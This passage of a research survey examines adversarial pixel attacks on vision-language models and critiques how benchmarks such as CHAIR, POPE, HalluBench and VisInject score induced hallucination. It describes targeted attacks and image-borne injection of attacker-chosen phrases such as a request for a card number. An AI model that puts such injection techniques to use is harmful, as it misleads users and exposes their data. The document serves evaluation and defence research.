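VAP suggests that a faint change to the pixels can correct some natural hallucinations. Some correct answers could be similarly easy for an attacker to turn wrong. VAP's small gains don't show that most natural errors are hard to correct, because VAP only estimates the gradient, which makes it a fairly weak optimiser. It also has no target answer, whereas an attacker knows exactly which answer they want from the model.

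### A claimed common root

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, argue that adversarial fragility and hallucination have one underlying cause. Their theory borrows its mathematics from the uncertainty principle in physics, which limits how precisely two linked quantities can be fixed at once. The two quantities here are the input, measured along some direction, and the sensitivity of the model's loss to small changes in that direction. The central result is

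$$\Delta m^{*}\,\Delta p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \Delta m^{*} = \Delta x\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Δx and Δp are the spreads of the two quantities across many inputs, and ρ is the correlation between them. High-loss inputs carry the most weight. A small Δm* means that the difficult inputs lie in a narrow band around the model's decision boundary.

According to the theory, training an image classifier narrows this band, which forces sensitivity to vary more and leaves some inputs easy to attack. Hallucination in a language model is the opposite condition, in which the prompt constrains the model too little and many continuations seem about equally suitable. The researchers locate an input between these extremes by measuring the absolute cosine similarity between the input and the gradient of its loss. A high value indicates fragility in a classifier, and a low value indicates a risk of hallucination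 in a language model.

None of their six experiments tests a VLM. Four use image classifiers. In one, the researchers trained a classifier while masking the pixels that contributed most to the similarity. Its accuracy under a standard PGD attack rose from almost zero to 78%, but was only 1.3% under an attack with a different loss. The other two experiments use a text-only language model on mathematics problems, where "hallucination" includes wrong steps and wrong final answers.

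On 500 of these problems, the similarity measure predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.69, almost the same as a simple measure of the model's confidence. In the other experiment, where each problem had five wordings, the similarity measure picked one of the best wordings in 83% of cases, compared with 81% for the confidence measure.

The theory also explains hallucination less well than fragility. Its inequality sets a minimum, which can explain why reducing one quantity increases the other. But the theory places hallucination far above that minimum, and the inequality doesn't explain why a model would end up there. That explanation depends on a separate assumption about weak prompts.

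Even if the theory is right, the two failures are opposite extremes rather than the same error. The theory also doesn't settle what happens when an adversarial image causes the hallucination, since the fragility would then be in the vision encoder and the false statement in the language model's output.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

Hallucination induced by Mirage seems to differ from natural hallucination in degree. The attack raises the error rate by a few percentage points, and the added errors resemble those the models already make. OPERA reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 by about as much under attack as without it.

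Targeted attacks are stronger evidence that induced hallucination differs in kind from natural hallucination, because the attacker mainly determines what the model hallucinates. The content of a natural hallucination depends on the scene, the question and the model's training, so a researcher can often guess it in advance.

But natural errors with a visual cause can arise in a similar way. An ordinary image can affect the model much as an object that isn't there would, as when PaliGemma reported a leopard in photographs of beads. GHOST creates such a misleading cue on purpose, and a representation-space attack produces the confusion directly in the visual tokens. The mechanisms therefore seem to differ in degree, but the attacker's control over the content is a difference in kind.

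That control matters for testing. For a photograph of a desk, even POPE's hardest questions are unlikely to mention a skier.

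## What do standard hallucination benchmarks show when images are perturbed?

Researchers most often measure object hallucination with CHAIR, which scores captions, and POPE, which scores answers to yes-or-no questions. Both use ordinary photographs from COCO. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reported scores on both as recently as November 2026.

Neither test was designed for attacked images. The scores are meaningful only if the model gives coherent answers and makes the usual kinds of mistake, so a model under attack can get a better hallucination score because it has stopped describing the image.

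### CHAIR

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced it in 2018. A program finds the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with a list of the objects in the photograph. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

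$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bench and a person, and the caption is "A cat sits on a bench next to a person." The caption mentions three objects, and one of them, the cat, is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_I is 1/3. For CHAIR_S, the whole caption counts as hallucinated. The caption also leaves out the dog, but neither score measures omissions.

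The S stands for "sentence", a term researchers don't all use in the same way. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) divides the number of sentences that mention an absent object by the total number of sentences. If one sentence in a five-sentence caption mentions an absent object, the result is 20% by this formula and 100% by the one above.

### How a collapsed caption gets a perfect score

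If an attack makes the model describe the dog photograph as "a collage of text", the caption is an induced hallucination, but CHAIR does not detect it. The caption mentions none of COCO's 80 object categories, so CHAIR_S counts it as free of hallucination and CHAIR_I has no objects to count.

An attack can appear to reduce hallucination if it produces enough captions like this. Suppose a model writes 500 captions and 250 of them mention an absent object, so CHAIR_S is 50%. An attack then changes 200 captions to "a collage of text", including 100 of the 250 that mentioned an absent object, and leaves the rest alone. Only 150 captions now mention an absent object, so CHAIR_S falls to 30%, even though the attack has ruined 40% of the captions.

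CHAIR would do just as badly on captions from real attacks. Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack on COCO photographs at 4/255 produced one caption that repeated "spider web" eight times and another that read "Armadillo is riding armadillo." The first is incoherent, so a hallucination score of zero is defensible, but that score doesn't reflect how badly the answer failed. The second makes a claim about the scene, but CHAIR would miss it because COCO has no armadillo category.

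The fixed list of objects also causes errors on ordinary images. *ALOHa* (2024) describes a caption that wrongly mentions a baseball player and a bat, and CHAIR detects neither error. ALOHa replaces the list with a language model and gives every object in the caption its own hallucination score, so it could in principle detect the armadillos.

CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) reports that when LLaVA-1.5's answers were limited to 128 tokens, 56.2% of captions mentioned an absent object. With a 64-token limit, 25.2% did, and CHAIR_I fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. An attack that shortens captions could therefore lower both scores without making the model more accurate. An attack that lengthens them could do the reverse, as Wang and colleagues note about the earlier attack that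 delays the end of an answer.

Reporting how many of the image's real objects a caption mentions would expose most of these cases, since a caption that says only "a collage of text" mentions none of those objects.

### POPE

POPE stands for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. The model answers questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and *SDCD* (2026) describes the task as balanced, meaning that the right answer is yes for half of the questions and no for the other half. Each setting has 3,000 questions, six for each of 500 images, according to *Cure or Poison?* (2025). The settings differ only in the choice of absent objects, which *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) explains as follows:

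- Random: any object category that is not in the image.
- Popular: the categories that appear most often in the dataset.
- Adversarial: categories that often appear alongside the objects in the image.

POPE's "adversarial" questions are hard questions about unaltered photographs, so a model's score on them is evidence about how it handles perturbed images only if the researchers also perturbed the photographs.

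*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* tests natural hallucination with POPE's adversarial questions and uses pixel attacks in a separate test. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* uses the term "adversarial inputs" for deceptive visual prompts and misleading instructions.

POPE's scores come from four counts. Let TP be the number of present objects that the model confirms and FN the number that it denies. Let FP be the number of absent objects that it wrongly confirms and TN the number that it correctly denies. Then

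$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. None of these isolates invented objects. The false-yes rate does:

$$\text{false-yes rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

### A model that always says no

An attack can lower a model's accuracy without making it report any absent objects. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 85% on clean images, and an attack makes it answer no to every question. It then gets all 1,500 questions about absent objects right and all 1,500 about present objects wrong, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The drop could be mistaken for a large increase in hallucination, although every error under attack is an omission.

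A model that always answers yes has the same accuracy as one that always answers no, although it hallucinates every absent object it is asked about. F1 favours the always-yes model, with a score of 67% compared with 0% for the always-no model.

Real models can differ in a similar way, even without an attack. The table compares the two imaginary models with two real ones that Jo and colleagues tested on clean images. For the real models, the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, averaged over the three settings.

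| Model | Accuracy | F1 | False-yes rate | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always yes | 50% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.8% | 85.6% | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 85.5% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 25.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL have almost the same accuracy, but LLaVA-1.5 confirms absent objects more than five times as often. Qwen-VL's accuracy is not much higher because it denies about a quarter of the objects that are present. An attack could shift a model from one pattern of errors to the other and barely change its accuracy.

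A drop in precision doesn't necessarily mean that a model hallucinates more. Precision falls when false yes answers increase, but also when the model confirms fewer real objects. For example, a model that confirms 1,335 present objects and 150 absent ones has a precision of 90%. If an attack reduces the confirmed present objects to 300 and the false yes answers stay at 150, precision drops to 67%.

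Evaluations therefore need to report separately the false-yes rate and the rate at which the model denies real objects, for both clean and perturbed images, because accuracy can't replace either one.

### Questions that POPE doesn't include

Even the false-yes rate covers only the objects in POPE's questions. Suppose an attack makes the model misidentify the dog on the bench as a cat, and the six questions for this photograph are about a dog, a bench, a person, a car, a chair and a cup. The model answers no to the question about the dog and answers the other five correctly. POPE records one omission and no hallucination, because none of the questions is about a cat.

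This would happen with most targeted attacks. In the random setting, each image comes with three questions about absent objects, drawn from nearly 80 categories. If the attacker's target is one of those categories, there is about a 4% chance that a question names it. Researchers who know the target can add a question about it, but they can't do this for untargeted attacks.

A direct question can also be too easy to reveal a hallucination. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 correctly said that no person was present when asked directly, so a POPE question would have recorded no error on this image. But when asked to describe where the person was, the model placed one near a yellow car.

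### Wrong labels and weak distractors

POPE scores answers against COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. If the annotators overlooked a chair, a model that correctly says the image contains one is marked wrong. Neuhaus and Hein re-annotated POPE's images in *RePOPE* (2025) and found more errors in some subsets than in others. Correcting the labels noticeably changed the models' rankings.

Label errors affect a comparison between clean and perturbed images less than they affect a single score, because the same wrong label applies to both images. They still matter when the attack changes the answer to a mislabelled question. For example, if annotators missed a chair and the model answers "yes" to whether there is one in the clean image but "no" in the perturbed image, its POPE score improves because the wrong answer matches the label.

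Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, point to a related problem with photographs: viewers may disagree about whether an object is there when it is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. They instead generated images in which the thing in question was meant to be missing or unreadable. Generation isn't fully reliable either, since only 717 of their 800 images passed a strict automated check.

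Another weakness is that POPE has become too easy for newer models. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* attributes this to how POPE picks absent objects, or distractors, using statistics about categories and ignoring what a particular photograph looks like. DASH-B, the benchmark of misleading photographs, exposed the same weakness through its choice of images.

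The proposed replacement, HOPE, uses 2,000 photographs from Objects365, which has 365 object categories. For each photograph, it uses six objects that are present and six distractors. One way of choosing distractors uses CLIP to find the absent categories that best match the photograph. Another attaches a false description to an object in the photograph, such as "red car" for a car of another colour, and people check that the description is wrong. Compared with POPE's method, HOPE lowered the precision of leading models by 9% to 23%.

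Part of the gain comes from choosing distractors that look like the real objects. This reduced LLaVA-NeXT's precision from 81.9% to 76.5%, but Qwen2.5-VL's only from 86.8% to 85.3%. Both tests used the same questions about present objects, so these drops reflect more false "yes" answers.

In another question format, the model picks the objects it sees from a list. With POPE's distractors, LLaVA-OneVision's precision rose from 81.2% to 87.7%, but its recall fell from 79.9% to 58.3%. The model seemed to hallucinate less, at least partly because it named fewer objects.

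HOPE used its CLIP search only on unaltered photographs, but the search might also be useful for attacked images. If the perturbation affects CLIP too, running the search on the perturbed photograph could suggest objects that the attack has added.

### Sentence and word scores on HalluBench

Wang and colleagues rejected CHAIR as a measure of their Mirage attack because it covers only 80 object categories and does not measure attributes or relations. If a caption says that a man is holding a bowl that is actually on the table, it still gets a perfect CHAIR score because both the man and the bowl are in the image. CHAIR would therefore miss many of the errors the attack is meant to cause.

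They used HalluBench instead, which consists of photographs from the Visual Genome dataset. Its annotations describe objects, attributes and relations, and people have added further facts about each image. GPT-4 receives this information and judges a caption one sentence at a time. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) defines this type of score for 200 Visual Genome images:

$$\text{SHR} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

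Here $s_i$ is the number of sentences in the answer for image i, and $h_i$ is the number that GPT-4 marks as hallucinated.

Wang and colleagues also report a score for hallucinated words. It is usually close to the sentence score, so it appears to count every word of a hallucinated sentence. If so, one wrong detail in a twenty-word sentence would make all twenty words count as hallucinated.

The different scores can disagree about whether an attack worked. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 with beam search.

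| Measure | Clean | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 116.2 | 96.6 | 108.0 | 103.6 |
| Hallucinated words per caption | 79.1 | 63.0 | 74.9 | 75.5 |
| Share of words hallucinated | 71.7% | 68.2% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| Hallucinated sentences per caption | 2.68 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.92 |
| Share of sentences hallucinated | 59.6% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |

At every perturbation budget, the share of hallucinated sentences rose, but the number of hallucinated words fell because the captions of attacked images were shorter. At 2/255, the share of hallucinated words was also lower than on clean images. A paper that reported only one of these measures could conclude that the attack increased hallucination or that it reduced it, depending on the measure.

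Sentence scores also don't change when a sentence that is already wrong gains another error. If the caption of a clean image contains "A man and a woman sit at the table" and the woman is invented, adding an invented child to that sentence doesn't affect the score. This is a serious limitation because GPT-4 already marks about 60% of the sentences on clean images as wrong.

On the other hand, a judge with full annotations would probably reject "a collage of text" as a description of a dog, so a collapsed caption shouldn't get a perfect score. The judge would probably also reject "There is no dog in the image", so the sentence score counts invented content and denials of what is there together. GPT-4's verdicts may also differ from people's.

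### Test sets for attacks and misleading questions

Robustness tests have their own standard scores, which mostly measure lost accuracy. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) perturbs images by up to 4/255 and 8/255. It scores LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which measures their overlap with human captions, and the model's answers to questions by accuracy. Both scores fall when the model invents an object, such as a cat, but also when it becomes vague or incoherent.

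Wang and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as hallucination in one of their tests. At 8/255, Mirage reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of general questions about COCO images, from 60.0% to 52.3%. An answer gets full marks only if at least three people gave exactly that answer, so a correct synonym can lose marks. Accuracy rose for some combinations of model and attack, which the researchers attribute to limitations of the human answers.

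Larger test sets now cover both robustness and hallucination. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiTrust-X, which has 32 tasks on truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers similar topics and includes models that generate images.

Other datasets focus on hallucination. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines the UniHall dataset with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that repeatedly changes inputs to find failures. Seth and colleagues built HALLUCINOGEN around questions that assume an absent object is present. Jiang and colleagues built Ghost-100, which varies how forcefully the user demands an answer.

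| Test set | What changes | Size | Domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTrust-X, adversarial captioning | Pixels | 100 images for the untargeted task in the 2024 version | Photographs of common objects | Accuracy and attack success rate |
| MMDT, adversarial part | Pixels | 1,948 images | COCO scenes | Accuracy |
| MMDT, hallucination part | Scene and question | 500 items in each of 6 scenarios | COCO scenes | Accuracy |
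| UniHall with fuzzing | Scene and question | 2,170 image-question pairs before fuzzing | General and specialist images | Four hallucination scores |
| HALLUCINOGEN | Question | 90,000 image-question pairs | COCO scenes and chest X-rays | Accuracy |
| Ghost-100 | Question | 800 images, each with 5 prompts | Synthetic images of text, clocks and scenes | Rate and severity of unsupported answers |

### Pixel attacks scored by accuracy

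MultiTrust-X and MMDT both contain pixel attacks and hallucination tests, but run them separately. For MultiTrust-X's untargeted captioning task, the original version, *MultiTrust* (2024), used a transfer attack with a budget of 16/255 and 50 steps of one brightness level each. GPT-4 judged whether each caption described the main object correctly.

In the newer version, some models' accuracy on this task fell from above 90% to below 20%, but the score doesn't distinguish between captions that invent something and captions that miss the object.

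The targeted task comes closer to measuring false content. Zhang and colleagues report that several models, including the commercial Qwen-VL-Plus, produced the attacker's chosen output more than half the time. When that output describes something absent from the image, each success is evidence of hallucination. The success rate doesn't include other content the model invents, such as the banana in the potato-peeling example.

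One of their experiments shows why a robustness score can't replace a hallucination score. They gave a LLaVA-based model a vision encoder trained to resist attacks. Its adversarial robustness score rose from 36.1 to 76.0 out of 100, but its basic truthfulness score, which includes recognising objects in ordinary images, fell from 54.5 to 45.2.

To make MMDT's adversarial images, Xu and colleagues moved each image's features towards those of a target image. They kept the images that fooled their surrogate models and used them to test other models. GPT-4o answered 97.7% of the object questions correctly, but only 53.8% of those about spatial relations. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from the target image.

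The hallucination part of MMDT uses other manipulations, such as red boxes around irrelevant objects, hypothetical changes to the scene and misleading text before the question. GPT-4o scored 44.6% on this part and 90.0% on the adversarial images overall. The gap doesn't show that pixel attacks are a smaller problem, because the researchers selected the hardest hallucination items they could find, while the adversarial images came from attacks on other models and may not have transferred to GPT-4o.

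### Hallucination scores without pixel attacks

UniHall has the most detailed scores of the five. Its Breakdown Hallucination Rate is the share of individual claims in an answer that the available evidence contradicts or does not support. This fits the three-part definition, which also applies to each claim separately.

Its simpler Generic Hallucination Rate can miss hallucinations. It counts an answer as hallucinated only if the answer matches a wrong answer that annotators listed in advance, as judged by text similarity or by GPT-4. Annotators listed less than one wrong answer per question on average, so an unexpected invention or a string of nonsense could count as free of hallucination.

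UniHall's overall hallucination rate also covers more than errors about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall rate of 29.8% combines 23.9% for objects, 42.6% for instructions and 27.2% for knowledge. The instruction category includes cases where the model should have refused to answer.

The fuzzing changes images visibly, for instance by adding distracting backgrounds or degraded copies of the picture. It also changes the questions, increasing their average length from 122 to 2,042. Hallucination rates rise, but when both inputs change, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the altered image. Zhou and colleagues list another benchmark, BEAF, that scores the difference between answers before and after a change. This is closer to the comparison the three-part definition requires.

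HALLUCINOGEN uses unaltered images and pairs each object or disease with 15 questions, such as where it is or what would happen if someone removed it. Most of the eleven models performed close to random guessing on most types of question.

Its automatic scoring would need changes for perturbed images. A program counts any answer without a word such as "no", "not" or "never" as a yes. If an attack turned the answer into "spider web" repeated eight times, the program would count it as a hallucination, as if the model had said the absent object was present. CHAIR would miss this collapse. Seth and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the answers, and on their unperturbed images the two methods mostly agreed.

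Ghost-100 tests whether a model invents a time for an unreadable clock, words for illegible text or an object that the scene only suggests. The prompts range from a neutral question to a coercive demand. One score is the share of answers that make an unsupported claim, and the other rates how confident and specific the invention is on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the requested information is always missing, a model that refused every request would get a perfect result on the first score, and an attack that made a model deny everything would look like an improvement.

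Several models almost never invented objects on Ghost-100 but often invented text or times. These models would score well on a test limited to objects, such as POPE. Such a test would also miss induced errors like the bank details that a small model added to a perturbed shipping bill.

### Does any benchmark combine the two?

None of these five test sets both applies a bounded pixel perturbation and measures all the false content in the answer. MultiTrust-X comes closest, but its targeted captioning task checks only for the content the attacker chose.

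Some studies have combined image perturbations with standard hallucination benchmarks. To test a method for reducing hallucination, *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (2025) computed perturbations on the vision encoders of several surrogate models, then scored other VLMs with POPE and CHAIR, using 500 COCO images for CHAIR. On perturbed images, a lower CHAIR score is good evidence for such a method only if the captions still mention the real objects.

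## Which scores separate false content from other damage?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that meet a success criterion, and many common criteria don't require the model to invent anything. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) defines success as any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. That works for an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. A VLM can word the same correct answer in many ways, so researchers usually count an attack as successful only when the similarity between the two answers falls below a threshold.

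Measured attack success depends heavily on the similarity threshold. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) converted each answer into a vector with CLIP's text encoder. They counted an attack as successful if the cosine similarity between the answers to the original and altered images fell below a threshold. They also compared pairs of answers to the same unaltered image. When they asked MiniGPT-4 for the main object, 42.5% of these clean pairs counted as successful attacks at a threshold of 0.9. An older attack on the same model had a success rate of 45.1%, so ordinary variation between answers could explain nearly all of it. At 0.8, the rates were 24.4% for clean pairs and 28.6% for the attack.

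Targeted attacks are usually judged by a criterion closer to hallucination. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) had the victim model caption both the attacked image and the target image. A language model then scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. Few captions seem to pass by chance, since AnyAttack, the weakest attack in their comparison, succeeded on 0.4% of 1,000 image pairs.

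A score of 0.5 can mean that the captions share a false object or only a similar setting. The best attack using the standard three surrogates had an average score of 0.59 and a success rate of 69.0%, so many of its successes may be partial matches. The success rate also depends on the judge. Two judges' scores correlated at 0.937 over 36,000 caption pairs, but the more lenient judge counted more successes at the same threshold.

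### Separating a changed answer from a chosen one

VisInject (Liu and Lao) replaces the single success rate with two scores. "Influence" measures how much the model's answer changes between the clean image and the attacked one, on a scale of none, slight, substantial or complete. "Precise injection" records whether the attacker's chosen content appears in the answer about the attacked image but not in the answer about the clean one.

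Liu and Lao used seven phrases as the attacker's content, such as "visit www.example.com" or "tell me your card number". For each phrase and each of three groups of small open VLMs, they optimised an image to make the models produce the phrase in response to any of 60 harmless questions. AnyAttack's pretrained network then turned each of the 21 images into faint noise, limited to 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary pictures. They asked every model in the relevant group 15 questions about each of the 147 altered pictures and the same questions about the clean versions, which produced 6,615 pairs of answers.

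DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, judged both scores. The table shows its verdicts on injection.

| Injection level | What the attacked answer contains | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The chosen phrase, word for word or nearly so | 2 |
| Partial | Something of the same kind, such as "account number" for "card number" | 17 |
| Weak | A fragment of the theme, such as "PRESIDENT" for a claim about an election | 31 |
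| None | No related content beyond what the clean answer contains | 6,565 |

Only 0.756% of the pairs contained any target content, and 0.030% contained the phrase itself. But an automated comparison of wording counted 66.4% of the answers as changed, meaning that their text similarity to the clean answer was below 0.85. The judge rated 46.6% as substantially or completely changed.

The 66.4% combines very different results from four models:

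| Model | Pairs | Wording changed | Substantial or complete change | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BLIP-2 supplied exactly a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, while the other three models changed theirs in more than 99% of cases overall. The 66.4% is therefore close to the two-thirds of pairs that came from those three models. Without BLIP-2, the judge's rate of substantial or complete change rises to 70%, and the share with any target content rises to 1.1%.

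Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 resists the attack because its connector passes on little visual information. But they also report that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and attacked images. A model that does this gives the same answer whatever the image shows, so BLIP-2's score of zero is weak evidence of robustness.

The attacks scored much higher on changing answers than on controlling them, but these scores don't measure how often the models hallucinated. If an attacked photograph of a dog leads a model to describe a sofa, and the attacker's phrase was about a card number, the judge should rate the answer as a complete change with no injection, the same rating it would give a string of nonsense. The injection score covers only content related to the attacker's phrase, and some of the phrases make no claim about the image.

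An injection can still be a hallucination. Both confirmed cases came from a screenshot of Python code. When asked to extract the text, Qwen2.5-VL listed "http://www.example.com" as visible text.

### How far the VisInject rates generalise

The low injection rate may be specific to this attack. Liu and Lao think that AnyAttack's network loses much of the phrase when it converts the optimised image into noise. This fits AnyAttack's 0.4% success rate in the comparison by Shahgir and colleagues, where stronger methods succeeded on about half or more of the pairs. The white-box attack VMA, which optimises the final image directly, made models produce the chosen text in at least 78% of cases.

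The study also used only seven pictures. Its data only partly support Liu and Lao's conclusion that injection works best on documents and screenshots. The four documents and screenshots produced 29 of the 50 cases with any target content, and the three photographs produced 21, which is about seven per picture in both groups. One of the four, a screenshot of a chat, produced none. The stronger cases fit the conclusion better, since every confirmed or partial injection in their selected examples comes from a document or screenshot.

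The judge was checked against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the paper describes as a "human labeller", so the check is weaker than it sounds. On injection, the two models' agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On influence, it was 0.64 on weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily.

Liu and Lao argue that the true injection rate is, if anything, higher than 0.756%, because DeepSeek missed some injections that Claude had found but raised no false alarms. The sample of about 100 pairs without injection is too small to show this. Zero false alarms in that sample is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, four times the reported injection rate. The two confirmed cases don't depend on the judge, because a text search would find them.

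### Asking about the target and the original

To test their TokRA attack, Zhang and colleagues asked the model directly about both the attacker's target and the original object. They asked four questions about each attacked image, each in a new conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

| Question | The model passes if it | Part of strict success |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main object? | Names the target | Yes |
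| Describe the image in one short sentence | Presents the target as the main object | No |
| Is there a [target] in the image? | Answers yes | Yes |
| Is there a [original object] in the image? | Answers no | Yes |

Strict success requires the model to pass the three marked questions and give linguistically valid answers to all four. The description isn't marked because the model can choose which object to present as the main one. For the first question, the judge accepts plurals and clear synonyms but rejects broader and narrower terms, so "animal" would fail if the target was a cat.

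Each image falls into one of four states:

- **Degeneration:** at least one answer is not valid language.
- **Source retention:** all answers are valid, but the model doesn't confirm the target.
- **Partial replacement:** the model confirms the target but doesn't name it as the main object, doesn't deny the original, or both.
- **Complete replacement:** the model meets the strict criterion.

Strict success undercounts hallucination because it also requires the model to omit the real object. A model that reports both the dog and a cat has hallucinated the cat, but this counts as only a partial replacement. The share of cases in which the model confirmed the target is a better estimate of how often the attack produced the chosen false content. At 4/255, this share was about twice the strict rate.

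Some of those confirmations might have occurred without the attack. The researchers' modified version of PA-Attack had almost no effect at 1/255, where the model denied the original object in 0.4% of cases and named the target as the main object in another 0.4%. Yet the model confirmed that the target was present in 8.1% of cases. Some source photographs may contain the target, or the model may tend to say yes.

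The name "source retention" can also be misleading. With the modified PA-Attack at 16/255, the model denied the original object in 31% of cases but confirmed the target in only 11%, so in at least a fifth of cases it denied the original without confirming the target. If the answers were valid, these cases count as source retention despite the denial. Splitting this state by the answer to the fourth question would separate attacks that had no effect from attacks that caused an omission.

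The four states also don't cover false content that the attacker didn't choose. A model that denies both the dog and the cat but reports a rabbit would be in the source retention state too.

### Rating how severe the damage is

Some researchers ask a language model to rate answers instead of sorting them into categories. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the captions of the clean and attacked images and asked it to rate hallucination and factual deviation from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 means the captions agree, 5 means noticeable false statements alongside some correct information, and 7 means many invented or incorrect details.

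The top of the scale mixes false content with other damage. Under the instructions, the judge should give a 10 to an "entirely hallucinated or nonsensical response" and treat refusals and irrelevant content as severe. A model that describes a cat instead of a dog can therefore get the same rating as one that repeats a meaningless phrase.

This seems to have affected the results. The attack added the same noise pattern, limited to 16/255, to every image. The table compares the average caption ratings with accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, some of them yes-or-no.

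| Model | Rating, two clean captions | Rating, attacked caption | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 80.0% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 2.0 | 8.5 | 75.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.6 | 8.6 | 78.8% | 42.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 got almost every VQAv2 question wrong under attack. A model that still gave usable answers to yes-or-no questions would get some right by luck, so LLaVA-1.5 had probably broken down. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues reported that LLaVA-1.5 and the older LLaVA often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases. Those two models also had the highest ratings in the study, at 9.30 and 9.58. InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL had ratings almost as high, although both still answered more than 40% of the VQAv2 questions correctly.

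Low ratings also need careful interpretation. Pairs of captions for the same clean image scored between 2.0 and 3.2 on average, depending on the model, so a rating of 3 after an attack may reflect only normal variation. GPT-4o rated the captions without seeing the images and used the clean caption as the reference, so it could give a low rating to a caption that corrected a mistake in the clean one.

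Liu and Wang used a scale that rates false content and nonsense separately. A 10 means that the answer is equivalent to the one for the clean image, 5 to 7 means a shift in meaning, 2 to 4 means hallucination, and 1 means gibberish. Averaging the ratings loses this distinction. If half of the answers are equivalent to the clean ones and half are gibberish, the average is 5.5, which could also result if every answer had shifted slightly in meaning. Reporting the share of answers in each range would avoid the problem.

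Any single scale also has to rank gibberish against hallucination. Gibberish is further from the correct answer, but readers will notice it at once, so a fluent description of a cat that isn't there is more likely to mislead them.

Severity is easier to rate when the judge is told that the requested content is absent, as with the illegible text and clocks of Ghost-100. *Tone Matters* (2026) uses that benchmark, and its judge rates only how firmly the answer states a false claim, without the image. Researchers could use the same method on attacked images by asking about an object that viewers agree is absent.

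To evaluate the Mirage attack, Wang and colleagues checked captions for hallucination and, in a separate task, had GPT-4 rate each caption's relevance and fluency from 1 to 10. A caption can therefore become less fluent without automatically getting a worse hallucination score.

### Counting invented and preserved objects

Guesmi and Shafique, who developed the object-hiding attack BCR, count the objects in captions instead of rating whole answers. A program extracts the objects from the clean caption c and the attacked caption c′ and reduces each word to its base form, so that "dogs" becomes "dog". Let O be the set of objects in the clean caption and O′ the set in the attacked caption. The grounded hallucination rate is

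$$\text{GH} = \frac{\big|\{h \in O' \setminus O : \text{the detector does not find } h\}\big|}{|O'|}$$

where $O' \setminus O$ contains the objects that appear only in the attacked caption. The grounding detector, GLIP, searches the attacked image for each of them and counts an object as found if its confidence is above 0.3.

Preservation is the share of the clean caption's objects that the attacked caption still mentions:

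$$\text{GP} = \frac{|O \cap O'|}{|O|}$$

The researchers also report semantic drift, which measures how much the meaning of the whole caption changed:

$$\text{SD} = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(c), \phi(c')\big)$$

Here φ turns a caption into a vector. Drift is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

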